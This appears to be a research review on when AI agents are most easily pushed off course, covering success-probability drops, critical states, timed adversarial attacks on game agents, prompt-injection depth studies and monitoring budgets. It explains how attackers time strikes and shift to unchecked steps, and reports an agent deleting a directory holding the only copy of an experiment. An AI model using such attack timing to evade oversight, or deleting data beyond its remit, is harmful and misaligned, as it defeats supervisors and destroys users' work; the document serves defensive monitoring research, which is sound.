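# When in a Trajectory an AI Agent Is Most Easily Pushed Off Course

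## Steps, success probabilities and three senses of a vulnerable moment

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that works on a task by taking one action after another. It searches files, runs commands or opens web pages, and reads the result before acting again. A task can take dozens or hundreds of actions. The agent can make a mistake at any of them, and an outsider can interfere at many of them, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page the agent will read. Researchers disagree about whether the risk is spread evenly across the sequence or concentrated at a few moments. This matters in practice because the person or program supervising an agent can make only a limited number of checks in a run, called the monitoring budget, and must either spread them over the whole run or save them for chosen moments.

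Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, describe a coding agent that went wrong long before its failure was visible. The agent had to repair a spacing bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. At step 5 it read the part of the library that had the bug. At step 6 it wrongly concluded that the spacing had to be handled in a different part, and ran a harmless file search to look there. It edited nothing until step 23, the first visible sign of failure came at step 31, and the run ended unsuccessfully at step 57. Shen and colleagues then restarted the agent from two points in this run. It fixed the bug in 9 of 32 attempts when restarted just after step 5, and in none of 32 when restarted just after step 6.

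### Steps, tokens and policies

*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, models an agent as a policy together with a set of tools. The policy, here a trained network, gives each possible next action a probability. The agent draws its action from those probabilities, so it can act differently each time it faces the same situation. A language model writes the action out in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it also draws each token from a set of probabilities.

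A step is one turn of the agent: its reasoning, one action and the observation that comes back. The sequence of steps on one task is the trajectory, or run. In the *AttriGuard* model, a run continues until the agent's output contains no tool call. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 trajectories, which averaged 28 steps for software repair, 33 for terminal work and 10 for biological data analysis. The longest had 200 steps. A step usually contains many tokens, so a decisive moment could be as short as a word or as long as a full step.

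A recorded run shows only one way the agent's attempt could have gone. To learn about others, researchers return the agent to a fixed point in the run and let it continue from there many times. Each continuation is called a rollout. Shen and colleagues started a clean copy of the software environment, re-executed the recorded commands up to the chosen step, checked that the results matched the record, and gave the agent its own earlier messages with nothing added.

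### The success probability and its drops

The share of rollouts that succeed estimates the success probability, V, which is the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given point. V(t) is its value just after step t, so V(0) is the chance of success before the agent has done anything, and at the end of the run V is 1 or 0. V depends on the agent and on how many steps it has left, and a stronger agent might well succeed from a point where this one almost never does. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) applies the same definition to a partly written solution of a problem, where V is the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far.

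Estimates of V are rough. Nine successes in 32 give 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.08, and 0 in 32 is consistent with a true value as high as about 0.08 at 95% confidence. In the matplotlib run, one of 16 rollouts from step 17 succeeded, so the task was nearly impossible by then, though perhaps not entirely.

The drop across a step is the success probability before it minus the success probability after it:

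D(t) = V(t−1) − V(t)

Similarly, *Rewarding Progress* (2024) had earlier proposed rewarding each step of a model's reasoning by how much it changes the likelihood of success, since a correct step may contribute nothing. A hypothetical run of five steps shows how drops in that likelihood behave.

| Step | V before | V after | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 3% |
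| 2 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Whole run | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 100% |

The drops add up to 0.70, the success probability at the start. On every failed run, the drops add up to the starting probability. Each value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, leaving V(0) − V(T), where T is the last step, and V(T) is zero on a failed run. Because the total is fixed, we can measure how much of it was lost at each step. A drop is negative when the success probability partly recovers. If step 3 had raised V from 0.30 to 0.40, its drop would have been −0.10, the drop at step 4 would have been 0.35, and the total would still have been 0.70.

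However, failed runs are a selected sample. Averaged over everything the agent might do next, the expected drop at any step is exactly zero, because V(t−1) is the average of the values that V(t) can take. Suppose that at step 2 of the invented run the agent goes wrong one time in three, and its success probability falls to 0.30. The other two times it must rise to 0.87, since (0.30 + 0.87 + 0.87) / 3 = 0.68. Step 2 stands out because these two outcomes are far apart. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) applies a related idea to game-playing agents, measuring how critical a situation is by how much the choice of action there influences the eventual reward.

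### Why a large drop need not mark a special step

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model in which an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would need for the work. Under this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks of about 19 minutes.

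Even this model produces large drops. In a task of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a fatal error, V starts at 0.599. If the agent survives six steps, V rises to 0.815 because only four steps remain. If step 7 is then fatal, V falls by 0.815 to zero. Subtracting the earlier gains of 0.216 leaves a net loss of 0.599, the starting value. The run shows a single large drop at step 7, even though that step was no more dangerous than any other. So finding that failed runs lose most of their chance of success at one step is not enough to justify concentrating checks on particular steps. The supervisor also needs a way to predict which step it will be.

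Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the risk is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord later came to think that the risk falls as a task goes on, and argues that success rates cannot support that view either, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, overall success is 70% at one hour, 53% at two and 43% at three. The apparent chance of getting through the next hour rises from 70% to 76% and then to 81%, although the actual chance is constant within each task. Zhao proves that the two commonly used families of curve can never rule out a risk that rises within each task.

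Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Anyone who reads the curves as risk within a run has to assume that they are. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. Comparing final results on short and long tasks is therefore a poor way to tell when a run goes wrong, and evidence about timing has to come from inside runs.

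### Exposure, susceptibility and consequence

Another limitation of V is that it measures only success at the task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. The run was still scored as solved, and V probably rose at the deletion step because clearing the directory removed an obstacle to the task.

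A moment in a run can therefore be "vulnerable" in three senses. Exposure is the chance that a disturbance placed at a given step reaches the agent. Susceptibility is the chance that the disturbance, once it reaches the agent, diverts it. Consequence is the expected loss if the agent goes off course at that step, allowing for any later recovery. Recovery affects that loss, since in the trajectories that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

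The first two are easy to confuse. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested indirect prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction is hidden in material that an agent reads while working. The instruction was placed in the output of the agent's first tool call, or its second, and so on, in 20 scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first call and 4 of 20 at the second, mostly because the agent encountered the instruction less often, not because it became more resistant. In 13 of the 20 trials at the second call, the agent finished before it reached the instruction. Among trials in which it did encounter the instruction, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first call and 4 of 7 at the second.

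Security practice has long kept these quantities apart. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency, has organisations estimate the likelihood that a harmful event occurs, the likelihood that it does damage once it has occurred, and the size of the damage. For an agent, the expected harm of a disturbance placed at step t is the product:

expected harm(t) = exposure(t) × susceptibility(t) × consequence(t)

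A hypothetical travel-booking agent reads the user's calendar at step 1, opens a page of hotel reviews at step 4 and fills in a payment form at step 9. Mistakes at steps 1 and 4 do little harm because the agent or the user usually corrects them, but a payment to the wrong account cannot be recovered.

| Step | Exposure | Susceptibility | Consequence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, calendar | 0.95 | 0.20 | $10 | $1.90 |
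| 4, reviews | 0.60 | 0.60 | $10 | $3.60 |
| 9, payment | 0.40 | 0.15 | $200 | $12.00 |

A disturbance is most likely to arrive at step 1, most likely to work at step 4, and most harmful at step 9, where the agent is hardest to divert. A study that reported only attack success rates would rank step 4 first, at 0.36, followed by step 1 at 0.19 and step 9 at 0.06.

The product is exact only if each factor is conditional on the one before it. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised formulas of this type in the analysis of terrorism, partly because they ignore correlations among the factors. The error can be large. Suppose that in half of all runs a disturbance diverts the agent with probability 0.8 and each diversion costs $10, while in the other half the probability is 0.2 and the cost is $100. The true expected harm is $14 per run, but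 multiplying the average probability, 0.5, by the average cost, $55, gives $27.50. Averaging the cost over only the runs in which the agent went off course gives $28, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives the correct $14.

### Chance errors and chosen attacks

Chance errors, such as a misread file or a tool that returns garbage, are not aimed at any particular step, and past runs can reveal how often they occur at each one. If a disturbance is equally likely to strike each of the three steps in the travel example, its expected harm is the average, $5.83. An attacker who knows the figures and can pick the step will pick the payment form, which raises the expected harm to $12.

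If a supervisor guards step 9 perfectly, the expected harm of a random disturbance falls to $1.83, because errors do not move elsewhere in response. The attacker, however, can turn to the hotel reviews and still expect to do $3.60 of harm. NIST calls this threat shifting and lists the timing of an attack among the things an adversary may change. Cox recommends that the defender stop treating the attacker's behaviour as a fixed probability, and instead work out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and choose a defence accordingly.

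Real attackers can rarely choose freely which step to attack. As Rashidi points out, they control particular sources of data. Someone who plants an instruction in a hotel's page cannot decide whether the agent opens that page at step 4, at step 12 or at all, because that depends on the route the agent takes.

### What different kinds of evidence can measure

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that change only when a disturbance occurs. In attacks on game-playing agents, the experimenter usually alters the agent's input directly, so exposure is certain and the loss of score combines susceptibility with consequence. Experiments that fix the opening words of a model's reply also guarantee exposure, and they test susceptibility at the first tokens. For planted instructions, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.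 This rate is the product of exposure and susceptibility, which can't be separated unless the experimenter records, as Rashidi did, whether the agent ever encountered the instruction. It also leaves out consequence, because it counts a trivial diversion the same as a ruinous one. *ToolHazard* (2026), a set of adversarial test environments, varies the step at which the agent first encounters the instruction and finds that attacks succeed more often when the encounter comes earlier.

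Restarts and resampling vary the point from which the agent continues but add no disturbance, so they measure V and how much the agent's own actions lowered it. Researchers have now measured such curves for coding agents. The curves do not show how easily an outsider could have diverted the agent at the same step. A routine file read may cause no drop in V in a recorded run and still be the step at which a planted instruction would have worked best.

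In annotated records of failed runs, a reader marks the first step that looks wrong, but the records don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently there. Raw counts of these marks can also mislead about timing, because every run has early steps and few have very late ones. Suppose 100 runs reach step 3 without a mistake and 10 reach step 100 without one. If four of the 100 go wrong at step 3 and two of the 10 go wrong at step 100, step 3 has twice as many first mistakes, but the risk is 4% at step 3 and 20% at step 100.

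Intervention tests also measure where help would do the most good. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 recorded runs, tried each of four kinds of help separately at every step but the last, and let every continuation run to its end. The rankings of the best steps for intervening in a run were only weakly correlated across the four kinds of help, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. Having a stronger model take over one action seems to work best at different steps from prompting the agent to reflect on its goal, so the best moment for a check depends partly on what the supervisor can do if the check finds a problem.

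## Critical states and timed attacks in game-playing agents

Much of the early work on timing used agents that play simple video games. Games have scores and can be replayed from the same point thousands of times, so experimenters can fairly easily measure how much a single action mattered. Researchers defined a critical state as one in which the choice of action greatly changes the expected result. They then tested whether an attacker who strikes only in critical states needs fewer strikes to do the same damage.

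### Reinforcement learning and action values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, such as +1 for winning a point in Pong (a video version of table tennis) and −1 for losing one. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define the value of a state as the total reward the agent can expect if it follows its policy from that state, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the only reward is 1 for completing a task, and delay does not reduce it, this value is the success probability V. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In Pong, Q is about the same for moving up and moving down when the ball is far away,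 but very different when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Most of the agents in this research learned through DQN or A3C. DQN trains a network to estimate Q, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C trains a network to output a probability for each action and an estimate of V.

### Measures of a critical state

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed two tests. One compares the best action with the average action:

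max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of available actions and t is a threshold that the user picks. The average is what the agent can expect if it acts at random for one step, so the left-hand side is the cost of one random action. The other test looks only at the policy:

H(π(·|s)) < t

H is entropy, which measures how evenly the policy π spreads its probability over the actions. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability falls on one action, and under this test low entropy is a sign that the action matters.

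How well the entropy test works depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary training can produce an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, even when the choice doesn't matter, so every state passes the test. Huang and colleagues used a training method that also rewards randomness, so that their agents acted at random when the choice of action made little difference. Even then, they found the Q test more reliable, because a policy can gain entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment.

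Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used the spread of Q instead:

importance(s) = Var_a[Q(s, a)], with every action equally likely

Karino and colleagues derived this formula by asking how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the final result. The total variance of the result is the variance of Q across actions plus the average variance that remains once the action is known, so the reduction equals the variance of Q. They counted the top 10% of states as critical. In a maze with a column of cliffs and a single gap, the square in the gap, where a step up or down is fatal, scored highest. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the score was high as the ball approached the paddle but low once the paddle was certain to hit it.

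Spielberg and Azaria had suggested something similar two years earlier, defining criticality as proportional to the variance of Q under the best possible policy. Because people rarely know the best policy, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) loosened the definition so that a person could estimate criticality. The new definition allows any measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how much the expected return varies between actions. The simplest version for Pong is 1 when the ball is moving towards the agent and 0 when it is moving away.

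They also raised the difficulty that a driver on a straight, empty road can hit a wall by suddenly turning the wheel, even though the state seems uncritical because small changes of speed or steering make no difference there. Suppose a car has ten possible actions. On the straight, nine are worth 10 and one, a hard turn, is worth 0. In a sharp bend, two are worth 10 and eight are worth 0.

| State | Best minus average | Variance | Best minus worst |
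|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Sharp bend | 8 | 16 | 10 |

The bend is eight times as critical as the straight by the first measure and less than twice as critical by the second. The two are equally critical by the third. The right measure depends on the disturbance. A random action loses 1 on the straight and 8 in the bend, while an attacker who can force any action can cause a loss of 10 in either place.

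Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it before computing the variance. If the agent makes the hard turn on the straight once in a thousand times, the variance there falls from 9 to about 0.1. This weighting seems right for predicting the agent's own mistakes, but it is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker tries to cause the actions that the agent almost never takes.

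All of these measures consider a single action, but a disturbance can last longer. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define true criticality as the expected reward lost when n random actions replace the agent's own, starting at step t:

c(t, n) = E[R | the agent's policy] − E[R | n random actions, then the agent's policy]

They estimate it by replaying the game from step t many times. In Beamrider, a shooting game, one random action usually did little harm, but 16 in a row usually lowered the score. A state can therefore be critical for a long error even if a brief one would do little harm there.

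A quite different approach needs no action values. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, trained one network to predict the final score from a video of the game, and another to give each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the frames by these weights masks the unimportant ones. The second network learns to minimise

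a × (prediction error from the kept frames) + b × (sum of the weights) − c × (prediction error from the masked-out frames)

where a, b and c are constants. It therefore has to keep few frames, keep enough of them to predict the score, and leave nothing useful behind. In a maze where the agent needed a key, the frames around opening the locked door scored 88 out of 100, while frames in which the agent tried the door without the key scored 51.

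To test the scores, Liu and colleagues disturbed a Pong agent's actions in the 30 highest-ranked states, and its win rate fell by 78 points. When they used the same ranking method on agents it had not been trained on, win rates fell by only 31 to 40 points. Disturbing 30 randomly chosen states lowered those agents' win rates by 50 to 63 points, so the learned ranking was worse than chance. Training the method on several agents fixed the problem, with falls of 77 to 85 points. Which states are critical thus depends on the agent as much as on the game. The method also finds frames that predict the result, even if a different action in them would not have changed it. For example, a frame that shows the ball already behind the paddle perfectly predicts a lost point that the agent can no longer prevent.

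### Whether critical states help people decide when to step in

Huang and colleagues developed their tests for people who supervise robots. They first ran a Pong study with 72 participants recruited online. Most participants saw a few states that an agent supposedly treated as critical, with its action in each. Some sets were correct, while others left out a critical state, included an unimportant one, or showed the agent making the wrong move. A comparison group read only that the agent won 95% of the time. All participants then rated their trust in the agent and said whether they would take over from it in each of six situations, two of them critical.

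Participants who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it much less. Omitting a critical state did not lower trust. Participants in that group were slightly more inclined to take over, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The lack of a clear reaction to the omission is a serious weakness, because an agent's own list of critical states will leave out any danger the agent has not learned to recognise. Almost half of the participants who had seen the agent handle the critical situations correctly would still have taken over in one, although they had no need to.

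In the main study, 60 participants judged two agents driving in a highway simulator. The agents crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states for each agent. To choose them, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of driving, took the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten clusters and picked the most critical state in each. A second group watched a minute of driving, and a third saw randomly chosen states.

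Participants who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), but the other two groups did not make this distinction. Participants who had seen the critical states also reported less trust in the worse agent, though this difference was not significant. Because participants answered questions about pictured situations and did not have to take control of a moving car, the result is stronger evidence that critical states help people compare agents than that they help people intervene in time.

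### Attacking a quarter of the steps

An attacker who can strike only a few times must choose when to do it, much like a supervisor who can make only a few checks. The attacks in this research alter what the agent sees. Neural networks can misread an image after changes too small for a person to notice, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that such changes, made to every frame, also mislead game-playing agents.

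Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether an attacker could do as much damage with fewer strikes, which would also be harder to detect. They wrote the attacker's problem as an optimisation:

minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L)

subject to b_t = 0 or 1 for every t, and Σ b_t ≤ Γ

L is the number of steps in the game, s_t is the image at step t, δ_t is the attacker's change to it, and R is the agent's expected total reward. The variable b_t is 1 if the attacker changes the image at step t and 0 otherwise. Γ is the maximum number of steps at which the attacker can do this, and it is much smaller than L.

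Nobody can solve this exactly for a game of realistic length, because a game of L steps has 2^L possible choices of when to attack. Even in a 100-step game, an attacker with 25 attacks can place them in about 2.4 × 10²³ ways. The attacker can't judge each step separately, because an attack changes the agent's action, which changes everything the agent sees afterwards. The attacker also has to choose the image changes together with the timing.

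Lin and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. For each state they computed a preference score, the probability of the agent's most likely action minus that of its least likely one:

c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

If six actions are equally likely, c(s) is 0. If one has probability 0.95 and the other five have 0.01 each, c(s) is 0.94. DQN agents have no action probabilities, so the researchers converted their Q estimates into probabilities with the softmax, which gives higher estimates higher probabilities. The attacker strikes whenever c(s) is at least β, a threshold chosen in advance. A higher β means fewer strikes but does not fix their number. At each strike, the attacker searches for a small change to the image that makes the agent take the action it would otherwise be least likely to take.

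One Pong game from the paper illustrates the rule. At step 25, the ball was far from the paddle, the score was below the threshold, and altering the image had no effect on the reward. At step 84, the ball was close, the score was above the threshold, and the altered image made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

The researchers tested the rule on five Atari games (Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command) with agents trained by DQN and by A3C. On average, attacking at 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking at every step. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most games, but not in Pong.

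Lin and colleagues also built an attack that lures the agent to a state the attacker chooses. The attacker trains a network to predict future images of the game from the current image and a series of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 possible series, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target state, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats the process. Finally, the attacker alters the agent's next image so that the agent takes the first action in the best series, observes the result, and plans again.

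For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the network's predictions were less accurate. The researchers generated the targets through random play, so the success rate measures how well an attacker can steer the agent, not how harmful the destination is. The attack does not depend on any critical state, which matters when choosing between even and concentrated monitoring. Forty small diversions can add up even if none looks important alone, and a supervisor who watches only the steps with high scores could miss them all.

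### Better rules for choosing the moment

Lin and colleagues compared their timed attack with constant attack, so it is unclear how much good timing helped them attack fewer steps. Attacking a random quarter of the steps might also ruin a game if constant attack is far more than is needed. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, made a fairer comparison on Pong. One version of their attack altered every tenth image, about 125 per game, and did not work particularly well. Another altered an image only when the agent's own estimate of V was above 1.4, about 120 images per game, and was much more effective. Timing therefore made a difference, at least for one agent in one game.

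Kos and Song's rule picks moments when the agent is close to winning a point and so has the most to lose. But the next action may not matter when V, the agent's estimate of its future reward, is high, because the agent may be about to score whatever it does. Kos and Song also tried computing a new alteration only every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. An attacker can therefore skip most of the computation, but still has to tamper with every image.

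Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the preference score for considering only the current step. They predicted the damage directly instead. At each step, their attacker goes through the possible wrong actions for the next N steps and uses a learned model of the game to predict the state M steps ahead, with and without the attack:

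damage = |T(state after attack) − T(state without attack)|

T is a measure of danger that the attacker designs for the task. The attacker acts when the damage exceeds a threshold. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, T was the distance from the middle of the road. The attacker tried 200 steering angles for a single step and looked three steps ahead.

Designing T requires knowledge of the task, so Sun and colleagues also trained an adversary that doesn't need T, a second agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, the adversary decides whether to attack and which wrong action to induce, until it reaches its limit on attacks. Sun and colleagues report roughly how many attacks each method needed to break the victim's performance.

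| Task | Preference score | Predicted damage | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not tested |

The learned adversary also needed only one to five strikes on four simulated robot-control tasks. In the two Atari games, attacks timed by the preference score matched the new method's effect with strikes at 9% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, down from the original 25%. The estimated share of a run that is critical therefore depends on the game and the agent, and it falls as attackers find better rules, so 25% is not a general figure.

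In the racing game, the preference score was high on a straight stretch (steps 65 to 95), because the agent could gain more reward there and strongly preferred to keep going. Predicted damage was highest near a corner (steps 105 to 135), where the car was unstable and one steering mistake could cause a crash. A strong preference for one action is evidence that the agent expects the action to matter, but it doesn't show whether the agent could recover from taking another.

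Such precision needs a lot of data. Sun and colleagues trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames. On the race track, the attack correctly predicted critical moments 81.5% of the time.

### Recent work on sparse attacks and defences

Later research has moved from games towards vehicles and other machines. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), on self-driving policies, also describes good opportunities for an attack as rare. It adds that an adversary trained under a cap on attacks has fewer chances to explore and so learns less about when to strike. Its method starts from expert knowledge gained on earlier tasks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes each alteration depend on what came before, whereas earlier attacks computed each one separately.

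*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which waiting for a special moment gains nothing. An adversary jams the link between a controller and a machine, which keeps repeating the last command it received until the jamming stops. Training penalised jamming time, so the adversary had to learn to jam as little as possible. It crashed all three simulated systems (a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a small drone) in every episode, against each of four controllers. Against a standard controller, it started jamming the pendulum and the cart at the first instant and continued without a break. It also attacked the drone almost immediately.

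The mathematics of the problem explains why an unbroken block works. Let W measure how far the system is from balance. Each jammed tick of the clock multiplies W by at most G², where G is a property of the machine, and W shrinks at a rate of at least λ whenever commands get through. After N jammed ticks,

W_end ≤ W_start × G^(2N) × e^(−λ × unjammed time)

For a given N, the right-hand side is largest when the unjammed time is zero. The same inequality gives a minimum number of jammed ticks for a crash:

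N ≥ log(W_crash / W_start) / (2 log G)

For the pendulum, G is 1.22 and the logarithm of the ratio is 3.29, so a crash requires at least 9 ticks of jamming. In practice, a simple block of jamming needed 30 ticks to crash the pendulum in 95% of trials. The formula gives a lower number because it assumes the worst case in every direction and uses a simplified model of the machine. Jamming at regular intervals failed against the pendulum's standard controller in 97% of episodes.

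Such systems accumulate damage during an attack and recover between attacks. The attacker gains a great deal by placing strikes close together, but very little by choosing when to begin. A supervisor would do better to look for several disturbances in a row than to wait for a critical state.

As a defence, Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on altered images, and it then resisted alterations both smaller and larger than those it had trained on. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) cites earlier evidence that agents can recover from intermittent attacks during training, but warns that such defences do not guarantee better performance under attack. Memory may help against attacks on isolated steps. Schott and colleagues describe research in which agents that based each decision on a sequence of observations suffered less from a disturbance in any one of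 them. But memory could also carry the effect of a single bad observation into later steps. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of robustness tests for agents that predict their environment with an internal model, includes attacks on every nth frame partly to check for this.

The clearest evidence for selective supervision comes from Grushin and colleagues. Their measure of true criticality takes too long to compute during a game, so they used a version of the preference score as a quick substitute. To calibrate it, they played 1,000 games, picked a step in each, and measured how much reward the agent lost after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 random actions. They then used the results to set a safety margin for each level of the score, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before there is more than a 5% chance that the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*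 (2023) had briefly outlined the same idea.

In Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. Checking a random 5% of decisions would be expected to cover about 5% of the losses, so targeting the smallest margins improved coverage about ninefold. However, no supervisor stepped in, and more than half of the losses fell outside the chosen 5%. The underlying score was also noisy. Many states with high scores were harmless, and in Pong some states with middling scores seemed to be more important than the network estimated. The ninefold gain applies to an agent's own errors, and an attacker who knew which decisions the supervisor was checking could attack the others.

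A small network can judge how critical a situation is. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes models for five robotics settings, each trained on records of whether rollouts succeeded or failed. The smallest, for a real robot, has 321 parameters. But two of the five score only the starting situation of an episode, so they can identify a risky task but not a risky moment within it.

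### What does not carry over to language agents

Most of these attackers had access to the agent's internals. The preference score requires the probability of every action, Kos and Song's rule requires the agent's estimate of V, and computing the smallest effective change to an image usually requires the network's weights. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page normally has none of these. The agents in these experiments also always received the altered input, whereas a language agent may never open the attacker's page. A company that supervises its own model has better access and may be able to use the same internal signals for defence.

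The size of the action set is a deeper problem. Pong has six actions, and Kos and Song note that several of them do the same thing. A language agent's action is a piece of text, and the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. The least likely text has a probability of almost zero, so the preference score is roughly the probability of the most likely text. Comparing the best action with the average action also makes little sense, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish.

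Measures that weight actions by the agent's own probabilities still work. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied one to language agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states from 70 tasks, the researchers sampled alternative actions and let the agent finish the task from there, always choosing its most likely tokens. They measured criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward across these alternatives. At more than half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect. At about 10% of them, the standard deviation was above 0.4, which means that between 20% and 80% of the alternatives succeeded if answers are scored simply as right or wrong. So language agents also have a minority of steps where the choice of action matters a great deal, although these runs averaged only about four states each. The critical states had higher entropy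 than the rest, whereas the test of Huang and colleagues assumes they have lower entropy. It is therefore unclear whether a supervisor should step in when a language agent is confident or when it is uncertain.

Games are also much easier to repeat than language-agent tasks. The method of Grushin and colleagues needs an environment that either behaves identically every time or can return to a saved state. A live website may do neither, and an agent cannot undo sending an email. Studies of language agents therefore use far fewer repetitions. Many language tasks also end in a single pass or fail, so an experimenter learns less from each run than in games, which often award points throughout. With 32 attempts, as in the matplotlib restarts, an experimenter can detect a fall in the success rate from 28% to zero but not one from 28% to 20%. The poor transfer between Pong agents suggests that a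 supervisor also cannot rely on a detector built for an earlier model.

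## Resampling experiments on single tokens and sentences

At most positions in a text, only a few next tokens are likely, even though a language agent's possible actions are almost unlimited. Rollouts are also easier to run on plain text than on an agent's trajectory, because there is no website or file system to restore. Several research groups have used rollouts on text to measure how the success probability V changes within a single answer. Most chose mathematics problems because a program can check the result.

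### Pivotal token search

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method, which Microsoft used to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model. The report calls a token pivotal if it changes V sharply in either direction. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o began a mathematics problem with a 0.31 probability of success, and the researchers sampled 529 completions after each token. V rose by at least 0.2 when the model wrote "negative", although "product" was twice as likely at that point. It fell by at least 0.2 at another unlikely token later. Unlikely tokens are not always pivotal, since many that were less likely than "negative" made little difference to V.

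Sampling after every token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers search by halving. They estimate V before and after a stretch of text and discard the stretch if the change is below a threshold. Otherwise, they split it in two and repeat the process on each half, down to single tokens. Any single token that changes V by more than the threshold is pivotal.

In an invented example, an answer has eight tokens and the threshold is 0.2. V starts at 0.50, and its values after each successive token are 0.52, 0.80, 0.50, 0.48, 0.46, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.

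| Tokens | V before | V after | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | split |
| 1–4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | discard |
| 5–8 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | split |
| 5–6 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 | split |
| 7–8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | discard |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 | discard |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.36 | pivotal |

The search finds token 6 after estimating V at four points, whereas a full scan would need eight. This difference grows with the length of the answer. In an answer of 1,024 tokens with one pivotal token and little other change in V, the search needs about 11 estimates.

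However, the search misses tokens 2 and 3. One raises V by 0.28 and the other lowers it by 0.30, so V is nearly the same at both ends of the first half. Abdin and colleagues note that the search is certain to find every pivotal token only if V moves in nearly one direction throughout. The search also returns nothing when an answer goes wrong gradually. If eight tokens each lower V by 0.05, V falls by 0.40 in total, but none of them is pivotal.

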